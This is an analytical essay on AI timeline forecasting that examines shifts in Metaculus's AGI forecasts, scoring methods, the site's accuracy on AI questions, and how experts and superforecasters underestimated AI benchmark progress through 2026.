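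In the largest recent move, the median date for general AI went from February 2033 to November 2030. This happened after September 4, 2026, if the October label is right. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra the day before the September reading, so the timing fits a delayed reaction to Astra. But there was a lot of other AI news in those weeks, and no forecaster's comment establishes the cause.

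The quartiles show more about the change than the median does. Compared with October 2025, the lower quartile for general AI came forward by less than seven months, from October 2028 to March 2028, while the upper quartile came forward by almost nine years, from June 2045 to October 2036. Forecasters had come to think arrival in the 2040s was much less likely, but arrival in the next year or two only a little more likely.

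The October forecast for weakly general AI put a quarter of its probability on dates that had already passed. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the question resolves to the day the successful system became public. A forecaster who thinks that Astra would pass all four tests should therefore put some probability on early September 2026. Some of the probability on past dates may also come from people who haven't updated old forecasts. If no system announced by late September qualifies, the median of the remaining distribution is in the middle or autumn of 2028, close to the July median. The apparent jump of almost a year may therefore mostly reflect forecasters' views on whether an existing model already qualifies.

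### Does the crowd always update in one direction?

Critics of Metaculus often say that its AI forecasts move gradually and predictably towards earlier dates, and that a sensible crowd would switch immediately to the dates it expects to reach. The principle is sound up to a point. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance today but fully expects to give it 60% next month should say 60% now. FutureSearch applies this rule to its own forecasts, saying that good Bayesians (people who update correctly on evidence) "shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update".

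That goes too far, as Lewis (2023) explains in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. A forecaster's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one, but she doesn't have to be equally likely to move up or down. At the start of 2027, for example, the forecaster with the 10% yearly chance gives AGI a 34.4% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. She is 90% confident that she will have lowered this to 27.1% by the start of 2028. In the other 10% of cases, AGI will have arrived and the figure will be 100%. The average is 0.9 × 27.1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 34.4%, which matches her current forecast. She therefore has no reason to lower it early, even though she knows it will probably fall.

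Critics who appeal to markets make the same mistake when they ask why nobody has already bid up a share that will probably rise. If a share has a nine-in-ten chance of rising by a dollar and a one-in-ten chance of falling by nine dollars, its expected change is zero, so its price is already right.

Steady movement in a forecast doesn't show that it is getting closer to the truth, either. A discussion under *You should expect to update in the direction of the truth* gives the example of someone drifting down a river that may have a waterfall. With each mile that passes without one, the traveller reasonably lowers their estimate of the chance that a waterfall lies ahead. If there is one at the very end, each of those updates moved the estimate further from the truth.

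Lewis's argument can justify a slow slide towards later dates, since most years are uneventful, but not the long run of moves towards earlier dates that critics complain about. Such a run would require either repeated surprises or forecasters who update slowly. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* describes how slow updating might arise. Its author says he neglects questions he doesn't follow closely, then revises his forecast when one of them reaches the front page, usually in the direction the crowd has already moved. He proposes checking whether a rise in the forecast on one day makes a rise on the next day more likely. A dozen readings over six years are far too few for that test, but they are enough to check the claim that the crowd *always* moves the same way.

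Of the eight changes in the general AI median from December 2024 to October 2026, four moved it earlier and four moved it later. The claim that the median keeps getting earlier describes the year from spring 2022 to spring 2023 well, but fits very little since.

Median dates are a slightly unfair test because they should move later as time passes without general AI. The principle applies instead to the probability that general AI arrives by a fixed date. The next table gives a rough estimate of the crowd's probability for the start of 2032, using the published medians and quartiles with straight lines between them. The last column starts from the same 50% in December 2024 and assumes a constant yearly chance of arrival and no news.

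| Date of reading | Crowd's chance of general AI by the start of 2032 | With no news since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 50% | 50% |
| February 2025 | 55% | 49% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 47% |
| October 2025 | 42% | 46% |
| October 2026 | 55% | 40% |

The probability rose, fell and rose again within a range of 13 points. It must also have been just over 50% in spring 2023, when the median was October 2031. So the crowd's answer to this question has hardly changed in more than three years, even though the headline date has moved between 2030 and 2033. The steady probability reflects optimism about AI progress, because each year that passed without AGI should have lowered it.

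Extrapolating the fall in Metaculus's forecasts would have predicted general AI too early. In the 2023 discussion of Leong's post, one commenter quoted a straight line fitted to the general AI forecasts, which were falling by 5.5 years per year. If that had continued, the median forecast would have reached the current date on October 9, 2025. A line fitted only to the forecasts since 2022 fell by 16 years per year and reached the current date on October 31, 2023. Both dates passed without general AI. Another reader had already warned that the conclusion could depend on the choice of line. He said the same data could show one steep drop in early 2022 followed by a nearly flat stretch, and later forecasts support his view.

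### New evidence, new members or a new reading of the question

The Community Prediction can move because forecasters change their minds or because new forecasters join. In April 2022, the number of forecasters on the easier question rose from 284 to 354 within a month, and about 60 of the newcomers arrived within a few days of the six-year drop. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so under the current formula 70 newcomers out of 354 would hold up to 87% of the weight. The drop could therefore have happened without any existing forecasters changing their minds. One commenter suspected this and asked whether anyone could separate the two groups, which would require each forecaster's history as well as the published curve.

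The brief dip in early 2025 raises the same suspicion. Between the December and February copies, the general AI question gained 62 forecasters and its median moved 21 months earlier. If those 62 were the latest to forecast, they could have held up to 56% of the weight. By August the median had moved back, and another 242 people had joined. A dip caused by lasting evidence about AI shouldn't have disappeared within six months, though later bad news about AI progress could have cancelled it out. By comparison, the easier question's median moved only three weeks between Metaculus's two 2024 copies, when seven people joined.

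The newest 59 of about 1,900 forecasters hold half the weight, so they could have caused the shift of autumn 2026 even if the other 1,840 left their forecasts unchanged. To do so, they would have had to give general AI, on average, a 64% chance of arriving by November 2030 and a little over 90% by October 2036. This assumes that the curve before the shift looked much like that of October 2025, as the similar medians suggest.

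Forecasters can also change how they read a question. Under Leong's post, one commenter asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI, since Microsoft researchers had seen "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Another replied that the question was only about its four tests. If the first commenter had entered a forecast and then read the reply, he would have moved his date later without any news about AI. As models came close to passing the tests, more people had reason to look up what the tests required, which may explain some of the later dates forecast from 2024 to 2026.

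A third Metaculus question offers a way to check how people read the other two. It asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. A superintelligence should be able to pass the tests for general AI, so the wait for superintelligence ought to be at least as long as the gap between the two AGI dates. A commenter in 2023 pointed out that it wasn't, and it still isn't. In October 2025, forecasters expected superintelligence 33 months after weakly general AI, but put general AI 68 months after it. (The median of a gap needn't equal the gap between two medians, and only about 330 people had answered the superintelligence question, but neither seems likely to explain a difference of almost three years.)

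By October 2026, the figures were 28 and 38 months, so most of the inconsistency had gone, almost entirely because the forecast date for general AI had moved earlier. One possible reason is that forecasters used to treat the harder question's robot test as a separate obstacle that could delay general AI into the 2040s, and now expect advanced AI to pass it soon after meeting the other requirements. That would also explain why the upper quartile moved so much further than the lower one.

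## How accurate Metaculus has been on AI questions

Nobody can score Metaculus's forecasts of when AGI will arrive yet, but by 2023 the site had resolved about 150 other questions about AI, on subjects such as benchmark results, company funding and new laws. Its forecasts on these questions were better than chance but less accurate than its forecasts across all topics, and forecasters were often overconfident.

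### From a probability to a score

Suppose Nora gives an event an 80% chance, and two other forecasters give it 60% and 50%. In the table, p is Nora's probability, o is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), and q is the probability she gave to what happened (80% if the event happens, 20% if it doesn't).

| Score | Formula | If it happens | If it doesn't | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
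| Brier | (p − o)² | 0.04 | 0.64 | lower |
| Logarithmic | ln q | −0.22 | −1.61 | higher |
| Baseline | 100 × (log₂ q + 1) | +68 | −132 | higher |
| Peer | 100 × (ln q − average of the others' ln q) | +38 | −80 | higher |

The last two are Metaculus's own versions of the logarithmic score. The Baseline score compares Nora with someone who knows nothing and says 50%, a forecast that earns 0 points. Metaculus adds up these scores across questions for one of its leaderboards, so people can climb it by forecasting a lot. The Peer score compares her with everyone else who answered the same question. This accounts for how hard the question was, but a high Peer score may only mean that the other forecasters were weak.

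The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when something unlikely happens. If a forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it happens, the forecast's Brier score is 0.980. A forecast of 0.1% would have scored 0.998, which is hardly any worse, but its logarithmic score would have been −6.9 instead of −4.6, which is much worse. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores because it wants good forecasts of rare events with large consequences.

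Metaculus averages each score over the whole period it planned to keep the question open. If the question resolves early, the score for the remaining time is zero. Without this rule, someone forecasting whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 could gain by starting near 100%, since the question can only resolve early as "yes".

Under this rule, forecasters can gain or lose very few points on the AGI questions. The weakly general AI question closes in 2200. If it resolves at the start of 2028, only 8 of its 180 years will count, so even someone who entered the best possible forecast on the first day would get a Baseline score of about 8. The average Baseline score on Metaculus's numeric and date questions was 13 as of November 2023.

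### Scoring a date

When a forecaster draws a probability curve over dates, Metaculus scores the curve's height, or density, on the true date, because the curve gives no single day a meaningful probability. Metaculus measures density relative to a flat forecast, which has a density of 1 everywhere on the scale. If the scale covers the ten years from 2025 to 2034, a flat forecast puts 10% in each year, so a forecast that puts 30% in 2030, spread evenly over the year, has a density of 3 there.

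When the true date has to fall within the scale, the Baseline score is 100 × ln(density) / 2. If the event happens in 2030, the forecaster with 30% on that year gets +55, the flat forecast gets 0, and a forecaster with 2% on that year gets −80. If the event happens after the last date on an open scale, Metaculus scores the forecast like an answer to the yes-or-no question "Will it happen after the last date?"

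This method gives no credit for a near miss. Suppose Ana puts all her probability in 2031 and the event happens on the last day of 2030. She gets −230, the worst score possible, while Ben, who spread his probability evenly over the whole date range, gets 0.

Ana does better on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the average, across all dates on the scale, of the Brier score for the forecast that the event will have happened by that date. Ana scores 0.033 and Ben scores 0.093, where lower is better. Logarithmic scores have more appealing theoretical properties, but a Metaculus researcher has said that in practice they probably add noise.

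### Metaculus's own results

In 2023, Metaculus staff members Peter Muehlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred analysed every resolved AI question on the site. These were 64 yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people, and 88 numeric or date questions, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 people. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Numeric and date questions (CRPS) |
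|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Saying 50%, or entering a flat curve | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The analysis replied to a critic who had found a Brier score of 0.237 on a smaller set of AI questions and called the performance close to random. On the full set, the Community Prediction's error was 17% smaller than the error from always predicting 50%. Picking probabilities at random would have given a score of 0.33.

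A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability p can expect a Brier score of p × (1 − p), which is 0.207 when p is about 29% or 71%. The crowd therefore showed some skill, but not much, since it did about as well as a calibrated forecaster who gave every question a probability of either 29% or 71%.

The crowd may well have been calibrated. Metaculus grouped the forecasts by probability and compared the forecasts in each group with the share of events that happened. About half of its 50% ranges for the true frequency contained the forecast probability, as they should if the crowd was calibrated. In a simulation that assumed perfect calibration, the Brier score was worse than the crowd's 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

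A forecaster who says 50% every time does no better than chance, but is perfectly calibrated if half of the events happen. Metaculus argues that nobody can conclude that the crowd was near chance, since the data can't rule out perfect calibration, but for this reason the conclusion doesn't follow.

The result for numeric and date questions is less likely to be luck. When Metaculus repeatedly redrew its sample of questions, the crowd did as badly as the flat curve less than 0.1% of the time. But a flat curve is easy to beat, as Metaculus says when explaining its Baseline score. The curve gives dates or values that no informed person would take seriously the same weight as plausible ones.

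Metaculus also says that its forecasters did considerably better on these questions than on yes-or-no ones. The two columns can't really show this, because a question's CRPS would halve if its writer doubled the scale by adding years in which everybody knew nothing would happen, even though nobody had forecast better.

The Community Prediction's Brier score in 2023, averaged over each question's lifetime, was 0.207 for AI questions and 0.127 across all topics. Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder than most, which is plausible because surprising research results can change the odds suddenly. But the scores alone don't show whether the questions were hard or the forecasting was poor.

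### Too fast or too slow?

Independent analyses disagree about whether the Metaculus crowd expects AI to progress faster than it does. Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, used the Community Prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. Across 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would occur, the forecasts implied that about 17 would, but only 11 did. If the forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent, 11 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

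Dillon treats this as weak evidence of a bias towards fast progress, because a general slowdown in AI would affect many of the questions at once. The crowd's Brier score was 0.203. Someone who knew in advance that 11 of the 41 developments would happen, and gave each a 27% chance, would have scored slightly better, at 0.196. Some developments failed to happen for mundane reasons. On one question, nobody seemed to have tried to improve the result, and on another, a system had met the technical requirements but its makers hadn't submitted it to a journal.

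The crowd had a different problem on numeric questions, where its ranges were too narrow. Of the 16 questions with a clear bearing on the speed of AI progress, 8 came out faster than forecast and 8 slower. But only two answers fell within the crowd's interquartile range, the middle 50% of its forecast, where about eight should have been. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would do that badly about once in 500 times. Both of those answers were counts of papers published on a topic, which usually follow a steady trend.

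Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found a bias in the opposite direction on one type of question. The funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned the forecasts in 2019, and 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. For each of those 69, Prieto looked up where the true value fell on the forecast curve. If forecasts are unbiased, the true values should spread evenly from the bottom of the curve to the top over many questions.

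AI systems scored higher on benchmarks than Metaculus forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of AI papers grew more slowly than they expected. Forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but the difference could be due to chance.

This could mean that AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while its effects on the wider world lag behind. Prieto is cautious about that reading because some of the computing questions tracked a list of supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on when conference deadlines fall. In reply to the analysis, Muehlbacher asked how likely the same bias was to appear in a new batch of benchmark questions, which is the right question to ask before trying to correct for it.

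The tournament forecasts were also overconfident. When they were too optimistic, the true value fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and 50th, although four times as many outcomes should fall in the second range. Both analyses therefore found overconfidence in numeric forecasts, but the direction of the error depends on the kind of question.

*How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?* (Hobbhahn, 2022) was more favorable, finding decent accuracy and calibration on 22 questions with forecasts from December 2020 and January 2021. Hobbhahn sorted the questions into the same four groups as Prieto (computing, papers, benchmarks and economics), so the two samples probably overlap.

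Prieto also found that the tournament's forecasts had an average logarithmic score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numeric and date questions on Metaculus. Higher scores are better, and a flat curve, which treats every outcome as equally likely, scores 0. About 70% of the forecasts beat the flat curve. Even good forecasts sometimes lose to it. Muehlbacher pointed out that a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats a flat one only two times in three, because unlikely sums such as 2 and 12 sometimes come up. He also thought the comparison with the rest of the site was unfair. Prieto scored the forecasts as they stood when each question closed, and many of the AI questions closed more than a year before anyone knew the answer, which is unusual on Metaculus.

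Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell as this gap lengthened, or that it rose with the number of forecasters. But that number ranged only from 25 to 100, and adding more forecasters may not improve accuracy beyond 25.

### Newer evidence

These results are dated, because most of the tournament questions resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and many of today's forecasters hadn't yet joined the site. Metaculus said in 2023 that it planned further analyses of its accuracy, but the latest ones focused on the crowd's record on AI questions appear to be from that year.

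Much of Metaculus' newer research is about forecasting bots. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* analyzes the bot tournament described earlier, covering 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews ways to make bots more accurate. One is to correct their probabilities using their earlier mistakes, which lowered their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Neither publication is a new test of how accurate the Community Prediction is on AI questions.

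### Which aggregate did better

Overall, the retired Metaculus Prediction was barely more accurate than the Community Prediction. The Brier scores of 0.107 and 0.108 given earlier were for questions resolved in 2021. Averaged over the lifetimes of all questions up to 2023, the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.122 and the Community Prediction 0.127.

One defender of the Metaculus Prediction claimed that it had outperformed the median forecast by 24% on yes-or-no questions between 2015 and 2021. A critic checked the published scores and found that its Brier score was only 4% to 6% better over the full period. On questions from July 2018 onwards, the Community Prediction did better, with a Brier score of 0.147 against 0.156 over the questions' lifetimes (lower is better).

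The 24% came from comparing average logarithmic scores of 0.519 and 0.419. The higher score was for a "postdiction", the forecast that Metaculus's latest formula would have produced. Metaculus had adjusted that formula using data from other questions, including some that resolved later. Nobody could have had those forecasts at the time, so the critic's figures are the ones to use.

The gap was larger for forecasts made well before the answer was known. The next table shows Metaculus's record in 2023 on yes-or-no questions about all topics.

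| Time before resolution | Questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.092 | 0.087 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 0.106 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 0.109 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 |

The rows cover different questions, because only those that stayed open for three years have a forecast from three years before resolution. The three-year scores can therefore be better than the one-year scores even if distant events are no easier to predict. The table also shows how much a score depends on when it is measured. By the day of resolution, forecasters often know the answer or can guess it from the news, yet Metaculus's track-record page showed the score at resolution by default.

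On AI, the Metaculus Prediction was clearly better on yes-or-no questions, at 0.182 against 0.207, but slightly worse on numeric and date questions. Muehlbacher's explanation is that the crowd was already overconfident on its worst numeric AI questions, and the Metaculus Prediction made those forecasts even more confident by extremising them.

### A few top forecasters or the whole crowd

The test mentioned earlier found that small groups of top forecasters almost always did worse than the full crowd. It used 1,033 yes-or-no questions on all topics, each with at least 50 forecasters. A Metaculus employee ranked the forecasters by their reputation before each question opened. The top five's pooled forecast did worse on average than everyone else's. The top thirty's did better than everyone else's, but only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters.

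Even removing the forecasters with the lowest reputations made the crowd slightly less accurate. This may be because the cut removed newcomers, who start with a low reputation, rather than bad forecasters.

A large crowd can also score better without having better judgment, because Metaculus scores a forecast for as long as it stands, and with 200 people on a question, someone is likely to update soon after any news. Ten excellent forecasters who all forecast on one afternoon and never return might have the best forecast that day and an outdated one a year later. The test therefore doesn't show how the same ten would do if someone paid them to keep up with the question. Mannes and colleagues (2014) found that small, select groups did slightly better than whole crowds across 90 datasets, though they measured accuracy with a scoring rule that isn't proper.

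### Metaculus and Manifold

Comparisons between forecasting websites are usually unfair because one site's questions may be easier. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* avoids this by comparing the sites on 64 yes-or-no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold, a play-money market. Over the period when both sites had each question open, the average Brier score was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold. Metaculus had the better (lower) score on 48 of the 64 questions.

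The gap is too large to be luck if the questions were independent, but many were about the war in Ukraine, so their outcomes may have been related. The bot's owner also said he picked the questions by personal preference. They came from Metaculus, so they suited its members' interests, and a Metaculus employee wrote the comparison.

Metaculus had far more forecasters on these questions than Manifold did. One reader familiar with Manifold said some of its markets probably had fewer than ten trades, which left obvious mistakes uncorrected. The result may therefore reflect the size of the crowd more than any advantage of polling people for probabilities over letting them trade. It also isn't a result about AI, since the bot's owner mostly chose questions on Ukraine and on topics popular with effective altruists.

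Two other projects compare Metaculus's accuracy with that of prediction markets. Manifund's *Comparing forecasting platform accuracy* describes a project that had matched 43 questions across Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold but was still checking its data for errors and hadn't reported results. A developer known as wasabipesto runs Brier.fyi, a still-updated site that compares Metaculus with three prediction markets.

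### Which questions the record leaves out

A track record can include only questions that have resolved, and most of the long-range AI questions haven't. In March 2023, 50 of the 199 questions in Metaculus's "artificial intelligence" category had resolved. In Dillon's sample, 7 of the 41 questions about dates had resolved by 2021.

Six of those seven events happened earlier than the crowd's median, but this doesn't necessarily show that forecasters expected AI to progress too slowly, because events that happen early are the first to be scored. Suppose forecasters are perfectly calibrated on 100 questions about unrelated inventions, each with a median date of 2040 and a 20% chance of arriving by 2026. By the end of 2026, about 20 questions will have resolved, all before their median dates. Anyone who scored only those 20 would wrongly conclude that the crowd was far too pessimistic.

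Dillon dealt with this by including the unresolved questions. On eleven of the 41, the crowd had given at least a 25% chance that the event would have happened by the time of the analysis. Its probabilities implied at least 5.75 events among the eleven. Four had occurred, or perhaps five, since commenters thought one of the open questions should already have resolved. This is weak evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon, the opposite of what the seven resolved questions suggest.

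Questions can also drop out of the sample because nobody resolves them. One person who had written many overdue AI questions told Dillon that he intended to resolve up to 40 within weeks, but eighteen months later he hadn't. Forty more answers would have enlarged the sample considerably, and we can't tell whether they would have made the crowd look better or worse.

The record also leaves out annulled and ambiguous questions, such as the one about the Loebner silver medal. These may not be a random selection. Question writers choose criteria to fit the outcomes that seem possible at the time, so the criteria are more likely to be unclear when something happens that nobody foresaw. If that happens often, the published scores leave out some of the events that most surprised forecasters.

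## How experts and superforecasters did against AI progress

Experts and superforecasters have usually expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. But many of the missed forecasts share a cause, so a long list of them is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Some forecasters were right, and a few expected faster progress than occurred.

### First results from the 2022 tournament

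The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
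|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts came closer on all four, giving each result between two and four times the superforecasters' probability. The Olympiad result still surprised nearly everyone. OpenAI's experimental model, which the company didn't plan to release for months, scored 35 out of 42 points, according to an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. OpenAI arranged its own marking, but Google DeepMind got the same score from the contest's official markers.

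Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual total was 0.01 million.

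Specialists in AI and in climate expected more change than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI specialists may have done better both because they knew more about AI and because they were used to expecting progress in their own field.

Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events or slowly changing quantities, which suit both rules. On the four AI questions, predicting no change would have done very badly.

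The tournament's forecasters also expected spending on computing power to grow slowly. According to an analysis on the EA Forum, the median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. The experts had started much higher and lowered their forecasts during the debate. Some teams argued that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for years, and one suggested that the recent spending might just be "researchers showing off".

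*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* soon described the 2024 forecast as already inaccurate, but how far off it was depends on how training costs are counted. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024* estimated that Google used $191 million worth of computing, at cloud rental prices, to train Gemini Ultra, which it announced in December 2023. Researchers who counted only electricity and the wear on a company's own chips put GPT-4 at about $40 million and Gemini Ultra at $30 million. Both groups' forecasts were far too low at cloud prices. If only chip wear and electricity are counted, GPT-4 alone had passed the superforecasters' median, but the experts' could still have been about right.

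Forecasters had underestimated AI before the tournament too. In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt hired forecasters through the company Hypermind to predict benchmark scores. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that they expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be 12.7% in June 2022, but it was 50.3%. That result was public by the time the 2022 tournament closed, but superforecasters still gave the subsequent progress on MATH only a 9.3% chance.

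Steinhardt's contests continued until 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated, while Hypermind's superforecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

### What the LEAP panel expected for 2026

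Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, joined the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel in August 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares his and other panelists' forecasts with events up to October 2026. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the conclusion in the title fits his earlier view, although he also judges his own forecasts too slow.

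Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a different group, the people who answered a survey on the website AI Digest. The table combines both comparisons with the forecasts above and one from AI Impacts' survey of researchers.

| What they forecast | Who, and when | Central forecast | Outcome | Source of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind forecasters, August 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Steinhardt |
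| Most expensive AI experiment by end of 2024 | 2022 tournament, October 2022 | $35m (superforecasters), $60m (experts) | $40m to $191m by end of 2023, depending on the method | Cost estimates described above |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents, for the year ahead | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents, for the year ahead | 60% | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
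| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents, for the year ahead | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd, 2025 (higher than most of LEAP) | 32% | 94% by September 2026, after corrections to the problems | Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd, 2025 (higher than the LEAP averages) | 23% | 53% by end of 2025, but see below | Todd |
| METR's 80% task horizon, end of 2026 | Most of LEAP, probably spring 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April or May 2026 | Todd |
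| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 | Todd, citing Epoch AI |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | about 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026, unverified | Todd |

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Panelists had forecast scores on the old set, so the 94% is probably a score on partly different questions. If every error had made a right answer count as wrong, a perfect solver would have scored only 58% on the old set, though some errors presumably did less harm. Part of the rise from about 40% to 94% may come from the corrections, and Todd's forecast of 97% for 2030 may have been impossible to reach on the original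 problems.

Most of the panel underestimated AI progress even without the corrections. AI had already reached about 40% by the end of 2025, six months before Epoch AI changed the problems. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and most panelists expected less than he did.

Todd blames part of his error on treating a benchmark score as if it rose in a straight line. He points out that going from 2% to 4% is as big an improvement as going from 10% to 20%. One way to extend this to the whole scale is to count how often the odds of solving a problem double. The best models solved under 2% of FrontierMath when Epoch AI launched it in November 2024, and 40.7% at the end of 2025, so their odds had doubled about five times in thirteen months. Nine more months at that pace would have taken them to 89%, while a straight line through the same two scores gives 67%.

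Todd's figure of 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro could be for the wrong difficulty level. The benchmark has competitive programming problems at three levels, and its creators reported in June 2025 that the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. Nobody who knew that would have forecast 23% on the medium problems for the end of 2026, so the panel's question was probably about the hard ones.

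Even so, the panel's forecasts on this kind of question were probably too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, which covers the panel's fourth set of questions, says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

METR's 80% horizon is the length of the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Todd says that most panelists expected AI to reach a three-hour horizon by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. METR added Claude Mythos Preview, probably the model in question, to its chart on May 8. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's horizons in a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11. If the three-hour forecast comes from that survey, many panelists forecast for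 December a level that AI reached before the survey closed.

METR also changed its measurements in 2026, adding a new set of tasks in January and making a correction in March that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, enough to turn 3.5 hours into 2.8. Forecasts from spring 2026 would already have taken both changes into account. People who forecast in 2025 were predicting a slightly different quantity, and the March correction would make their forecasts harder to exceed than under the old measure.

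The revenue figures are easier to check. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's was above $40 billion. The two figures together exceed the $100 billion Todd gives and the $90 billion superforecasters had expected for the end of the year. But the Anthropic figure comes from an unnamed source, and neither company has published audited accounts for the period.

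Todd also says that most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and that the true figure was 5.7%. Researchers working with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that people used generative AI in 5.7% of US work hours in August 2025. The measure may therefore be hours rather than tasks, and the year-end figure could have been higher.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

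In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers' median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. That is about four years later than in the previous round, even though their date for machines that can do every task moved five years earlier.

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that one of its unreleased models had solved a Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the proof is right, the survey's median was 28 years too late. But mathematicians haven't yet validated the proof, and Todd says doing so could take several years. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, waits at least two years after a solution appears in a suitable journal and requires mathematicians to have generally accepted it, so it can't award the prize before late 2028.

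The survey's question doesn't require a Millennium problem, so another famous problem would do. Todd says that by October AI "had solved hundreds more important open problems", but the *Economist* article he links to reports only that OpenAI claims to have solved them. According to The Next Web, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same model on October 6. Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. With so many results, some are probably correct, but mathematicians would have to judge whether any of those problems is as important as the survey's example.

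Respondents may still have thought 2026 was possible, even with a median of 2054. Someone who thinks the chance is the same every year, and that the cumulative chance reaches 50% after 29 or 30 years, gives about a 4% chance to the first 21 months. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts its easier question, which also counts substantial help from AI. Their median of 60% by 2040 implies about 6% in the first year, again assuming the same chance every year. Todd gave 7% by December 2027, and calls his forecast "woefully off".

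Few people predicted anything like this. Todd says Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### Forecasts that were right or too fast

The AI Digest survey is the best counterexample to the claim that everyone underestimated AI progress. Its respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath in 2025, and their median forecast for the end of that year was higher than Todd's later forecast for the end of 2026. But their forecasts were too low for OSWorld, which tests whether AI can operate a computer, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The respondents chose to answer a survey about AI progress, so they probably followed the subject more closely than most people.

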